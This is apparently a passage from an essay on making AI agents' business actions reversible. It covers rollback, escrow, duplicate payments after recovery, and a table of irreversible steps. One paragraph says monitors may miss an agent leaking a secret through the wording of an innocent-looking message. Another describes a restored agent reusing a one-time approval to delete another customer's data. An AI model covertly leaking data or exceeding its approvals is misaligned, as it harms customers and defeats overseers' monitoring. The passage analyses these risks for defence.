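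STRATUS judges each repair only by its result, which works because the result is available within minutes and the repair is reversible. Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the score μ is never higher after a repair than it was when the fault appeared, assuming that an undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the service at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens during a repair, such as sales lost while a faulty version is running. The score leaves out confidentiality, so STRATUS could keep a repair that fixed the fault but exposed customers' data.

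There is little evidence from everyday use for rollback and similar practices. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the support comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Apart from studies of agents that run cloud services, the paper found only one study of agents in production.

### What stays irreversible

The methods cover some of a firm's steps much better than others. None of these papers tests escrow, cancellation clauses or physical safeguards with AI agents, so most of the table is based on reasoning, not experiments.

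| Step | What could make it more reversible | What would stay irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | An exit clause or a trial order | Fees, and rejected bidders who have taken other work |
| Deleting data | Delayed deletion and backups the agent can't reach | Business lost before someone restores the data |
| Releasing data | A link the firm can withdraw, or an encrypted file | Whatever someone has already read or copied |
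| Changing a machine's settings | A trial on one machine and an automatic return to the old setting | Injuries and spoiled goods |
| Using a scarce resource | Escrow, or using only part of a sample | Time, and the part already used |

When an agent controls machines, what matters most is how quickly a change can be reversed. If the agent raises the temperature limit of a cold store, software can try the change in one room and reverse it when the room gets too warm. Frozen vegetables may survive a few minutes of warming that would ruin a vaccine. Automatically restoring the old setting can't undo a worker's injury, so the firm also needs safety limits that the agent can't change.

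A laboratory agent can keep half of a tissue sample in reserve if the other half is enough for the test. Time can't be kept in reserve, and holding a bid for review may make a firm miss the deadline. The firm may be able to submit early and correct mistakes afterwards if the customer accepts changes until the deadline.

Released data are the hardest case, because the firm can't make people forget what they have learned and can only delay their learning it. If the agent sends a link instead of an attachment, the firm can withdraw the link before anyone opens it. The firm can also send an encrypted file and withhold the key until someone has checked the recipient.

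Monitors may also be especially likely to miss irreversible steps, as miclchen points out. For example, an agent can leak a secret through the wording of an innocent-looking message, which is hard to detect and impossible to take back. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad steps, and 5% of bad steps are irreversible. If the monitor missed irreversible steps at the same rate as others, 0.5% of bad steps would be both missed and irreversible. If it misses half of the irreversible steps, the figure is 2.5%.

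### When recovery does harm

Attempts to recover from an error can cause new ones. Suppose the agent pays an invoice but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again the firm may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such failures in 12 workflows, including payments and database changes. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation got lost and the software simply retried, they recovered in only 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete, and 58% of all runs contained a duplicated action. When every receiving system recognised and ignored repeated requests, recovery rose to 97% and there were no duplicates.

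A receiving system can recognise a repeated payment only if it carries the same reference number as the original. When software restores an agent to an earlier point, the agent may make up a new number for a payment it has already made. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found duplicate payments in all ten trials with a restored agent and in none of the ten trials without restoring. A restored agent could also reuse a manager's one-time approval to delete a different customer's data, unless the receiving system had recorded the approval as used. The firm should keep reference numbers and records of used approvals somewhere that restoring the agent doesn't affect.

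Agents are poor at restoring an earlier state on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate computers and found that even the strongest had a limited ability to do this. The best open-source model succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Dedicated software also has difficulty when one task has changed files, a database and an outside service. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers have studied coordinated rollback within several kinds of system, but not across different kinds that a single agent has changed. The software must also preserve other people's later work, which simple undo commands erased in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

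Outsiders may act on a step before the firm reverses it. If Atomix reserves a hotel room and cancels it an hour later, the hotel may already have turned away another guest. A cancellation fee compensates the hotel but not the guest. Similarly, a supplier may have already bought materials for an order when the firm cancels it, so it will probably charge more for an exit clause that leaves it with this risk.

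### Delay and carelessness

Holding steps back avoids some of these problems but delays the work. An ordinary email from the purchasing agent has a 1% chance of causing a $200 loss, so even a hold that caught every mistake would save an average of $2 per email. Holding can also cause confusion because, as miclchen notes, an agent that believes it has sent an email may write a follow-up that reaches the recipient first.

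An undo button could also make people careless, though none of these studies provides direct evidence of this. Some of the reduction in care would be sensible. Once the exit clause has limited the possible loss on a contract to $5,000, a $40 review reduces the expected loss by only $30, so the firm is right to skip it. If the firm also chose its suppliers less carefully and the chance of a bad contract rose to 4%, the free clause would still be better than the review. At 5%, it would not be, even if the firm noticed every mistake in time.

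The firm may also give the agent more to do. Miclchen counts the wider access people will give agents when they can catch or undo mistakes as a benefit, and often it will be. But if undo reverses 90% of harmful steps and the agent takes ten times as many steps, the firm will have as many lasting mistakes as before, and with 20 times as many steps it will have twice as many.
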